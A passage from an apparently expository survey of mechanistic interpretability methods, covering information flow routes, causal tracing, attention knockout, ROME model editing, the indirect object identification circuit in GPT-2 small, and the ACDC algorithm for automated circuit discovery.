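Information can be traced backwards through a network from its prediction. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) represent the network as a graph. Each node is one position's vector after an attention block or after a layer, and the edges into it are the vectors that add up to it. Their procedure starts at the final vector, scores every incoming edge, keeps those above a threshold τ and repeats this at the nodes those edges come from. The resulting graph shows the routes that contributed most to that prediction.

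The score depends on how close each incoming vector is to the sum. If y = z₁ + … + zₘ, then

proximity(zⱼ, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖zⱼ − y‖₁, 0)

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing each proximity by the total gives importances that sum to 1. Take y = (4, 2) as the sum of (5, 1), (1, 1) and (−2, 0). The length of y is 6, and the three vectors lie at distances of 2, 4 and 8 from it. Their proximities are therefore 4, 2 and 0, and their importances are 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The third vector gets no importance even though y would have been (6, 2) without it. A component that mainly subtracts from the stream can therefore disappear from the graph.

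For the attention block, the incoming vectors are the vector already in the stream and one vector from each head for each source position. Each head's vector is the transformed source vector multiplied by the attention weight, as in the earlier example with "The" and "le". The method treats the attention weights as constants for each prediction, so it can show that a head moved something from "le" to "of", but not what made the head attend to "le".

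Ferrando and Voita tested the method on GPT-2 small with the Mary sentences. Earlier patching work had already identified most of the heads in the routes, but the routes also included several heads that patching had missed and that were active on almost every sentence. These extra heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for sentences with three different names. This is expected because patching detects only what differs between two prompts, while the routes include everything that contributed, even if it would contribute to any sentence.

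They also looked at prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 32. Earlier work had patched in activations from a prompt whose start year ended in 01. In the information flow routes, the heads that mattered for ordinary years mattered about as much for 01 and became less important only for 00. They explain that a model must still compare numbers to continue correctly after 01, because 00 would be wrong. They conclude that patching is fragile because its results depend on which contrast a person chooses. Their own comparison also depends on that choice, although routes computed without a contrast do not.

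Speed is the clearer advantage. Ferrando and Voita's method took 5 seconds on 50 examples, compared with the 8 minutes they cite for an automated search based on patching. They could therefore study Llama 2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, on 1,000 ordinary sentences. The most important heads in its lower layers included some that attend to the previous token and some that merge the pieces of a split word. Some of the most important heads for addition were among the least important on ordinary text.

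*The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models, used both information flow routes and path patching, which patches one component's influence on another along chosen connections. It notes that information flow routes don't need matched prompts, but tend to include more generic components and produce larger circuits. A more basic limit of information flow routes is that they are found without changing anything in the network, so a large vector that is the same on every input gets a high score whether or not any later component depends on it.

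### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced factual recall by intervening. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching in the denoising direction:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save the vector at every position and layer.
2. Run it again, but add random noise to the initial vectors of the subject tokens ("The Space Needle"). The standard deviation of the noise is three times that of the token vectors.
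3. Repeat the noised run with the same noise, but restore the saved vector at one position and layer.

The total effect is the drop in the probability of "Seattle" from the first run to the second. The indirect effect of a vector is its denoising effect, the rise in that probability from the second run to the third.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) shows a trace of this prompt in which noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring a vector raised the probability to 0.46, the indirect effect would be about half of the total effect.

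Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues found an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The indirect effects were large at the last position in the final layers and at the last subject token ("le" in the example) in the middle layers. The first result is unsurprising, because a vector restored just before the output already contains the answer. Restoring the single vector at the last subject token in layer 15 had an average effect of 8.7 points, or 47% of the total. The effects at different sites cannot be added as shares of the total, because information that passes through both sites can restore the answer at either.

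Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of the MLP and attention blocks separately. At the last subject token, the average effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 points for attention, while attention mattered more at the last position. To check that the MLPs use the restored information, they restored the vector at a given layer but froze all MLP outputs at that position to their values from the noised run. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers then had little effect, while restoring one in higher layers worked almost as well as before. Freezing the attention blocks produced no such difference between lower and higher layers. The middle MLP layers therefore seem to turn a vector that identifies the subject into one that can produce the answer.

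Meng and colleagues inferred from this pattern that the middle MLP layers store facts about a subject and retrieve them at its last token, after which attention copies the result to the end of the sentence. The average effects are better evidence for this location than for the claim that facts are stored there. The heights of the peaks also depend on the method, since the MLP peak shrinks when tokens are swapped instead of having noise added. The averages also hide variation, and *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that many traces of factual sentences do not show the division between MLP layers and attention that Meng and colleagues describe.

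### Cutting the connection

Causal tracing shows where a restored vector is sufficient to recover the answer, but not when the information leaves that position. Geva and colleagues addressed this with attention knockout. An attention head converts its scores into weights with softmax, so setting the score between two positions to minus infinity makes the weight exactly zero. Doing this for every head in a layer stops all direct flow between the two positions in that layer. The remaining weights still sum to 1, so they grow. If a head at "of" had put 0.6 on "le", 0.3 on "in" and 0.1 on "of" itself, blocking "le" raises the other two weights to 0.75 and 0.25. A knockout therefore also amplifies the other sources, which could account for some of the damage.

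Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to chosen positions, in windows of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. They used windows because information that cannot cross in one layer may cross in the next. They tested about 1,200 facts per model, all of which the model completed correctly. Blocking attention to the subject tokens in the middle to upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation ("is in the city of"), reduced it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last position therefore receives the relation before the subject, whichever the sentence mentions first.

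They used the logit lens to find out what the subject's vector contains when the last position reads it. They took the 50 highest-ranked tokens at the last subject position and measured what percentage appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. This "attributes rate" rose through the layers to almost 50%. It was only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL when they averaged the initial vectors of the subject's tokens, so most of the associations come from the layers in between. Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers at that position reduced the rate at layer 40 by about 88%, while zeroing those of attention blocks reduced it by less than 30%.

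The last step was to see what attention delivers to the end of the sentence. For 68.2% of the facts in GPT-2 XL, at least one attention block added a vector to the last position whose top-ranked token was the model's final answer. This fell to 30.2% when the last position could not attend to the subject. MLP blocks produced such a vector for 31.3% of the facts. Geva and colleagues therefore describe recall in three steps:

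1. Early MLP layers enrich the vector at the last subject token with many associations of the subject.
2. Attention carries the relation to the last position.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject's vector.

Meng and colleagues had also placed retrieval at the last subject token, but with attention copying the result. Geva and colleagues give attention a larger role. When a head delivered the answer, that answer had an average rank of about 1,000 in the logit lens at the subject position, so the head did more than pass on the top-ranked token. This evidence is limited because the subject's vector might represent the answer strongly in a direction that the unembedding does not read, and the head would then only have to translate it. The head weights offer some independent support. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3%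 in GPT-J, some head's value and output matrices mapped one of the subject's tokens to the answer among its top ten tokens. For most of the facts, the weights alone gave no sign that a head stored the association.

### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues tested their account by editing. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second matrix W of one MLP layer as a memory that maps a key vector to a value vector. The key k* represents the subject, and an optimiser finds a value v* that makes the model produce a new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. ROME then changes the matrix to

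Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k* cancels the denominator and gives exactly v*. The matrix C describes the keys that occur in ordinary text, so the update changes the values for those keys as little as possible. On 10,000 test statements, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the target answer 99.8% of the time, up from 22.2%. But fine-tuning one layer by gradient descent reached 99.6%, so the success rate alone is weak evidence that ROME had found the right place.

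Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work best at the layers where causal tracing finds the strongest effect, as they should if tracing shows where a model stores a fact. In GPT-J, tracing located many of the 652 facts they studied outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method edit. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit there, measured as the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers.

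Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to predict edit success across nine layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%. Tracing could hardly improve the predictions here, because ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time on average at every tested layer except the last. The layer variable may mostly separate that one layer from the others. But the result does not depend on this ceiling. When they repeated the analysis with three other editing methods and with variants of the task, such as erasing or strengthening the original fact, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, and the tracing effect still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

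The task most favorable to causal tracing was fact forcing, in which the edit had to make the model give the true answer despite noise on the subject tokens. It therefore had the same input and goal as causal tracing. Even there, always editing an early to middle layer worked better than using the trace to choose the layer.

One possible explanation is that MLP layers add to the residual stream in turn, so an edit in one layer may outweigh what several others contribute. A fact may be stored in layers 16 to 20 and still be easy to override by editing layer 6. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so, although they note that transformer layers are not freely interchangeable.

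They defend tracing by replying that it shows which vectors carry information about the answer during a run, which is a separate question from where a change to the weights will produce a new answer. A trace can therefore be correct and still be a poor guide to editing. Mueller and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey, where they suggest judging components chosen for editing primarily by how well the edited model performs. But if the questions are separate, a successful edit is also no evidence that the trace was right, which removes the second half of Meng and colleagues' case. Tracing was still of some use for editing, since ROME works better on average when it targets the last subject token than when it targets other tokens.

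Whether an edit succeeds also depends on what counts as changing a fact. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* tested whether ROME edits carry over to reversed statements and to synonyms. In both GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, the edits scored much lower on these than on the edited statement. The study concludes that ROME changes an association between particular tokens rather than the model's knowledge of the subject.

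### Does the account hold in newer models?

The experiments by Meng, Geva and Hase and their colleagues centred on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) extended them to 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The newer ones included LLaMA 3 models from Meta, Qwen 2.5 models from Alibaba, and versions of both that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1.

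In most of the GPT and LLaMA models, causal tracing showed the familiar strong effects in early MLP layers at the last subject token. In the Qwen models, early attention blocks at the same position also had strong effects. Each DeepSeek model resembled the model it was built on, which suggests that this kind of further training preserves the pattern.

A second test gave a different result for Qwen. Choe and colleagues restored a vector in the noised run but held one block's output at its noised value, much as Meng and colleagues had done with the MLPs. They tested each kind of block at the layers where its effects were most concentrated.

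| Model | Loss of the restored effect, MLP held | Loss of the restored effect, attention held |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84% | 0% |

By this test, attention matters least in the models where tracing had made it look important. Choe and colleagues suggest that information can bypass a blocked attention layer. They therefore ran a third test, setting the outputs of five consecutive attention or MLP blocks to zero and counting how many of the model's top 50 tokens were still related to the subject. Blocking early attention greatly reduced this count in the Qwen models, and Choe and colleagues conclude that these models rely more on early attention than on MLPs.

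The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because zeroing five blocks in a row can push the stream outside its normal range, and the middle test still shows a large role for MLPs. Early attention may also matter for a reason other than storing facts. It has to bring the earlier pieces of a name to the last subject token. If information from "Space" and "Need" doesn't reach "le", the MLPs can't retrieve facts about the Space Needle. Ferrando and Voita found that heads that merge word pieces were among the most important in the lower layers of Llama 2, which fits this reading. Choe and colleagues leave the cause open, and consider both architecture and the way models split names into tokens. Their methods also gave conflicting results outside the Qwen family. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, causal tracing showed no clear role for attention at the last subject token, but zeroing the early attention blocks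 caused a clear drop.

Each of these prompts requires recalling only one fact. Answering a question such as "In which country is the city with the Space Needle?" requires finding the city and then its country, and the three-step account does not cover where the second lookup would happen. Researchers have since used attribution graphs, which link the interpretable features active on one prompt, to study how models answer such questions.

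### Withdrawing evidence from an image classifier

Once information has moved to other positions, changing the activations at its original position may not remove it. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) measured when this happens in image classifiers. They used photographs in which the background is a misleading cue, such as a bird in front of water, and paired each with a version that lacks the cue. They then ran the classifier on the original image and applied noising to the cue's region, replacing the activations there, one layer at a time, with those from the version without the cue.

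Let z be the score of the predicted class on the original image, z₀ its score without the cue, and zₗ its score after the replacement at layer l. The withdrawability of the cue at that layer is

Wₗ = (z − zₗ) / (z − z₀)

If the score is 8 with the water and 5 without it, and a replacement at an early layer lowers the score from 8 to 5.3, then W = (8 − 5.3) ÷ (8 − 5) = 0.9. If the same replacement at a late layer lowers the score only to 7.7, then W = 0.1. They also measured locality, the share of the total difference between the two runs' activations that remains in the cue's original area.

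In 80% to 89% of the image pairs, depending on the dataset and model, locality declined before withdrawability. In the layers between the two declines, the cue had spread, but replacing its original area still removed most of its effect. Withdrawability fell and stayed low in 86% to 93% of the pairs, at a median of 57% to 66% of the way through the network. Wang and Lu call this point "evidence lock-in".

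The paper's subtitle says that classifiers keep using cues after their removal, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. The cue stays in the image throughout, and the experiment changes only one area of one layer. Wang and Lu themselves make the narrower claim that changing the original area is no longer sufficient to undo the cue's influence. Some lock-in is also inevitable in a transformer that classifies from a separate global token, because changes to the image positions cannot affect the output once that token has gathered information from them for the last time. The informative result is the depth at which lock-in happens, as with the layers where the subject's information reaches the end of a sentence.

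The measurements helped to choose where to intervene. Wang and Lu trained a small module to replace the cue's activations without access to the cue-free image, at a layer chosen separately for each input. On a dataset of land and water birds, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was 75.8% with standard training, 91.4% when the module always used the single best layer, and 93.8% when the layer was chosen for each input. This contrasts with the result for ROME, but here the correction is nearly the same operation as the measurement, since both replace activations in the cue's area with cue-free ones. ROME rewrites a weight matrix to produce a new answer, and a causal trace does not measure how well that will work.

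## What does a complete circuit look like, and how was it found?

The three-step account of factual recall describes whole blocks of layers and hardly any individual parts. For the indirect object task, Wang and colleagues traced the answer back through GPT-2 small head by head and sorted the circuit's 26 heads into seven groups, each with a proposed role. Yao and Prakash (2024), in *Circuit Discovery*, count this study among the first to explore the entire circuit behind a task. By 2024 the circuit was the most studied in any language model, according to Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*.

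Wang and colleagues claim that the circuit carries out a simple algorithm. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the steps are:

1. Identify the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Many networks could follow these steps. The circuit is a claim about which heads carry them out in this network and what information the heads pass to each other.

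### Sentences with no right answer

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences by filling 15 templates with common first names, places and objects. The model's mean logit difference of 3.56 on these sentences is the baseline for every experiment in the study. The researchers also filled the same templates with three unrelated names to make reference sentences with no right answer, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to".

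To ablate a head, they replaced its output at each position with the average output at that position across reference sentences from the same template. Averaging across templates would have mixed grammatical roles, because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

They had first averaged over ordinary task sentences, which was a mistake. In a companion post, *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification*, they explain that this average removes information about which name is repeated but preserves the information that a name is repeated, because every task sentence repeats one. Ablating the heads that detect the repetition therefore had little effect, and those heads looked unimportant.

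### Path patching

Activation patching measures everything that a head changes downstream. Suppose patching an early head lowers the logit difference by 1.5. Of this, 0.2 might come from what the head itself adds to the logits, 1.0 from its effect on where a later head B attends, and 0.3 from its effect on another head C. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced in this study, measures one such route at a time. The researcher picks a sender (the early head) and a receiver (for instance the query of head B), then runs the model four times:

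1. Run the model on the clean sentence and save all activations.
2. Run it on the reference sentence and save the sender's output.
3. Run it on the clean sentence with the sender's output from step 2, while holding every other head's output at its clean value. Record the value that the receiver would take.
4. Run it on the clean sentence once more, set only the receiver to the recorded value, and let everything after it recompute. Measure the change in the logit difference.

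Holding the other heads fixed in step 3 stops the sender from affecting the receiver through them. Step 3 still recomputes the MLPs, so a "direct" effect in this study may pass through MLPs but not through other heads. To measure a head's direct effect on the answer, the researcher uses the final vector at the last position as the receiver. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 sentence pairs.

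### Backwards from the answer

The search began with the paths from each head to the logits. Patching these paths one at a time caused a large drop for only three heads: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. (The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from 0.) These heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on "Mary". The more strongly they attended to a name, the more they added to its logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

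This suggested that the heads copy whichever name they attend to, and Wang and colleagues tested this using the heads' weights. They took the vector at a name's position after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by a head's value and output matrices as if the head attended only to that name, and decoded the result with the unembedding. For each of the three heads, the name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads *name movers*.

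In the same experiment, patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 unexpectedly raised the logit difference, so on normal runs these heads push the model away from the right answer. They also attend to names, but write in the opposite direction. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of their output, the heads scored 98% on the copying test, against 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculate that these *negative name movers* make the model less confident, which would limit the penalty in training when it is wrong.

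Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to Mary rather than John. A head's attention depends on its queries and keys. They reasoned that the key at "Mary" could contain little about the task because the name comes so early in the sentence. They therefore chose the name movers' queries at the last position as the receiver, and found four heads with a large effect: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they patched all four paths at once, the name movers attended less to Mary and more to the first "John". They named the four heads *S-inhibition heads* (S for the subject, John).

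*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) independently supports this group. In its patching experiments, the smallest set of last-position heads sufficient for the task consisted of three of these four. No single head scored above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466, against a threshold of 0.9.

An S-inhibition head could steer the name movers away from John by passing on his name or his position. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. Swapping the first "Mary" and "John", for example, keeps the repeated name but changes where it first occurs. Over six combinations, the result was close to

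logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

where p is 1 if the position is the original one and −1 if it is the other name's, while t is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name. With the right name and the wrong position, the formula gives −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32, and the measured value was −0.99. The position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. It appears to be relative to the second "John", since adding words at the start of the sentence left the logit difference unchanged, though Wang and colleagues call their evidence for this small.

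The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", yet their output contains the position of the first. Earlier heads must have brought that information to the second "John", so Wang and colleagues next took the S-inhibition heads' values as the receiver. Of the four heads that stood out, two (0.1 and 3.0) attend from the second "John" to the first, and they called these *duplicate token heads*. To test this label outside the task, they gave the model sequences of 100 random tokens, each sequence repeated once. Both heads were among the three that attended most strongly to the earlier occurrence of the current token.

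The other two heads, 5.5 and 6.9, attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". This is how *induction heads* behave, which researchers already knew from other work. If a text contains A followed by B, and A comes up again, an induction head attends to B and raises its logit. On the random sequences, both heads attended to the right place and favoured the right continuation.

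An induction head can find "went" only if another head has recorded at that position that the previous token was "John". Path patching to the induction heads' keys at "went" identified heads 2.2 and 4.11. On random tokens, these two heads attended to the previous token more than any other heads did, which supports calling them *previous token heads*.

Wang and colleagues then patched the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads together. Changing the position information caused a drop at least 88% as large as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position caused less than 8% of that drop. The duplicate token and induction heads therefore seem to supply the position and not the name.

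Patching the keys of the S-inhibition heads also turned up three less clear-cut heads. Heads 5.8 and 5.9 attend to "went", but 5.8's attention weight there is below 0.1, and 5.9 also attends to tokens before the first "John". Head 0.10 attends to the first "John" but did not stand out on random tokens. Wang and colleagues called all three "fuzzy" and included them in the circuit.

### Ablating the name movers

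Since every group contained several heads, Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any by ablating all three name movers at once. This should have removed most of the model's ability to output the right name, but the logit difference fell by only 5%.

When Wang and colleagues repeated path patching to the logits on the damaged model, the main contributors were now heads that had contributed little before, which they called *backup name movers*. The negative name movers also did less harm, and head 10.7 began to help. The researchers suspected that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, had made the model robust to missing parts, but they did not test this.

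Wang and colleagues included in the group the eight heads that had an effect above 2% and belonged to no other group, a selection they call arbitrary. Only four of them behave much like name movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to Mary and the first "John" and copy both, one favours John, and one attends to the second "John" and lowers the logit for John.

*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) also found, using group ablations, that these heads matter only when the name movers are missing. Ordinary patching gives these heads low scores, which *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) attributes to their interaction with the rest of the model.

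The finished circuit, in the order in which information flows through it, looks like this:

| Group | Heads | Attend from | Attend to | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | record that John came before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | signal the repetition and its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | supply the same signal by another route |
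| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last "to" | second "John" | steer the name movers away from John |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last "to" | "Mary" | raise Mary's logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | last "to" | "Mary" | lower Mary's logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | last "to" | varies | replace missing name movers |

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

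Wang and colleagues defined three tests to check whether these heads are the whole circuit and whether each of them belongs in it. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F(C) the mean logit difference when they ablate every head outside C. They never ablate the MLPs.

**Faithfulness** asks whether the circuit performs as well as the model. The gap

|F(M) − F(C)|

should be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit on its own reached a logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the model's 3.56.

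A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits and succeeds if either one works, as in an OR gate. One sub-circuit alone would then be perfectly faithful. **Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same heads. For every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

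should be small, where C∖K is the circuit without K. In the example, if C is one sub-circuit and K is all of it, the circuit has nothing left while the model still succeeds, so the score is high.

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups, such as all name movers, and found only small scores. They then used a greedy search, which builds K by adding the head that makes the most difference at each step. This produced scores of up to 3.09, so the circuit and the model can respond very differently to the same damage. The subsets it found mixed heads from several groups (one contained 9.6, 9.9, 5.5, 5.8 and 2.2), and Wang and colleagues could not explain what they had in common.

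**Minimality** asks whether every head belongs. For each head v, there should be some subset K of the other heads for which

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. After the removal of the other three S-inhibition heads, for example, removing 8.10 as well lowers the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24, a drop of 22% of the model's total. For the backup head 9.0, the best drop they report is from 0.45 to 0.41, or about 1%. All 26 heads reached at least 1%, which is a low bar, especially since the researchers could pick a favourable K for each head. Passing it shows that a head can matter after some ablation. It does not show that the intact model needs the head.

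Faithfulness alone establishes little, as a comparison with a smaller circuit shows. Wang and colleagues built a version with 13 heads, leaving out the backup, negative and fuzzy ones. It came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the full circuit's 0.46. It did worse on completeness when they tested random subsets and whole groups of heads, but the greedy search gave both versions similarly high incompleteness scores. The 13 extra heads in the full circuit closed the gaps that the researchers knew how to look for, but left others that they found only by searching without knowing where to look.

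The 87% figure also depends on the procedure. Miller and colleagues ablated the edges outside the circuit instead of the heads, which they consider closer to the original claim, and got a median well above 100%. Replacing activations with values from single reference sentences, instead of averages, gave lower scores. Results varied widely between sentences, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

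In a comment on the companion post, one of the original researchers later reported results from a stricter test, causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that the difference should not matter. With the MLPs left alone, the model kept about 50% of its logit difference. Under a more detailed hypothesis, which also specified where the name movers get their keys and values, it kept 22%.

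### Testing the algorithm with new sentences

If the model relies on repetition to rule out John, repeating Mary should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause. The model then gave John a higher probability than Mary 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary sentences. Adding a sentence about John instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors. One of them came up with the idea in about an hour, although they admit that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit.

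The prediction succeeded only in part. With both names repeated, the algorithm has no name left to output, yet the model still preferred Mary in about three quarters of cases. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the isolated circuit on similar sentences and found that it did better than the full model:

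| Sentences | Full model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Mary twice, John twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Mary three times, John twice | 1.23 | 3.17 |

They traced this to the ablation. In the circuit, the heads that detect repetition receive information only from the second "John", because the paths from other words had little effect on ordinary sentences. Ablating those paths in the new sentences prevents the circuit from detecting that Mary also occurs twice, so the test procedure itself supplies the name to avoid. In the full model, the S-inhibition head 8.6 splits its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John". The original tests could not have revealed this difference, because only John occurs twice in ordinary sentences.

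The heads generalized to the new sentences better than the algorithm did. When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on those sentences, they found all the original heads again, along with some additional edges.

Even on ordinary sentences, performance varies more than an average of 3.56 suggests, and a circuit that explains the average success does not explain the failures. In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, ronakrm ran the model on about 9 million sentences, built from the original names and half of the templates' variants, and found that it regularly fails for some names, such as Lisa. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* scored the model more strictly and found a failure rate of 93% when the object was "the keys", compared with 7.5% for seven other objects.

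### What the explanation leaves out

Wang and colleagues studied only attention heads. Ablating any single MLP layer except the first did little harm, but ablating all the layers after the first together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. The circuit does not describe what these later MLPs do, though they are essential as a group. It also does not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", or how the induction heads' output comes to encode a position. Wang and colleagues also skipped checks on the weights of the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time.

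### Labels and judgement

The evidence for the label "name mover" is among the best in the study because it combines an effect on the answer, an attention pattern and a test of the weights. But these results don't establish that the heads' purpose is to move names, as the label implies, because the experiments cover one kind of sentence and a list of first names. Most of the name movers, including the backup ones, also promoted the right continuation in the sequences of random tokens, which suggests that they copy other things too.

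Some labels fit even less well. Induction heads are named for predicting the next token in a repeated sequence, which here would be "went", but in this circuit they indicate a position. Head 10.7 has since gained a second name, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) calls it the copy-suppression head, following work by McDougall and colleagues. The label "backup name mover" covers heads that behave in several different ways and are grouped mainly because they fall above a threshold.

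In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked such groupings without relying on labels. They swapped the weights of two heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Swapping head 10.0 with another name mover changed them less than swapping it with a head from another group. Over the whole circuit, the published groups scored 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1 that rewards similarity within groups, while random groups scored −0.28. The groups are therefore real to some extent, but the test doesn't check whether their names are right. In another model, Pythia-160M, they examined a head that earlier research had labelled a previous token head. On ordinary text, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

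Path patching is mechanical, but Wang and colleagues decided where to apply it. They chose the reference sentences, ruled out the name movers' keys by argument, set the threshold for backup heads and decided when to stop. In an earlier abstract, they counted 28 heads instead of 26. Later methods automate much of the search for heads and edges, but they still need a task and a set of prompts.

The choice of task may have mattered most. In the companion post, Wang and colleagues describe their approach as "streetlight interpretability", because they picked a behaviour they expected to be able to explain. The task has discrete steps and a single right answer, and its sentences are easy to generate. Even so, the logit difference varied between sentences with a standard deviation of about 40%, which they could not explain. They suspect that the model uses slightly different circuits for different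 templates, and that they found the one that was most active on average.

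## Can circuits be found automatically, and how is a circuit judged?

Wang and colleagues chose by hand which paths to patch at each stage. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide this work into three steps. First, researchers choose a behaviour, prompts and a metric. Then they decide which parts of the network to treat as units. Finally, they patch repeatedly, removing every connection, or edge, that the behaviour does not seem to need. This last step is the slowest, but it is mechanical enough to automate. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges if the graph includes the MLPs and each head's query, key and value count as separate inputs.

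### Pruning one edge at a time

The algorithm that Conmy and colleagues propose, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts from the whole graph and prunes it:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and save every activation.
2. Start at the output and work back towards the input. At each component, take the incoming edges one at a time.
3. Replace what the edge carries with its corrupted value, keep all earlier removals in place, and run the model on the clean prompts.
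4. If this moves the output further from the full model's output by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.

The usual distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two sets of next-token probabilities, P from the full model and Q from the pruned one:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(token) · ln(P(token) / Q(token))

The KL divergence between the full model's and the pruned model's output distributions is zero if the two agree and positive otherwise. If the full model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the pruned model gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.37.

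Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on behaviours that people had already analysed. One was completing sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where GPT-2 small gives higher probability to two-digit numbers above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which belonged to the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand. These edges covered all five types of component in that circuit.

Step 4 compares each removal with the current graph, so the result can depend on the order of removal. Suppose two edges are redundant, as in an OR gate. Removing the first changes nothing, so ACDC discards it. Removing the second then destroys the behaviour, so ACDC keeps it. In the reverse order, ACDC would keep the first edge instead. Conmy and colleagues report that the order did affect their results in one case. Small losses can also add up, since a thousand removals that each worsen the score by slightly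 less than τ can together worsen it by almost 1,000τ. The threshold therefore doesn't guarantee a faithful circuit, and researchers have to measure faithfulness afterwards.

A search designed to keep a single score high also tends to drop components that lower it. Removing a negative name mover head raises the logit difference, so a search that keeps only edges whose removal lowers the logit difference discards that head. ACDC missed these heads when it used the logit difference, and with KL divergence it recovered them only at very small thresholds.

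The choice of corruption mattered at least as much. Two of the test networks were tiny transformers compiled from a known program, so the correct circuit was known. ACDC did poorly on both when it replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, but it recovered the circuit perfectly, at any positive threshold, when it replaced them with zeros. Yet in ordinary language models, zero is the replacement value that researchers trust least.

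### Scoring every edge at once

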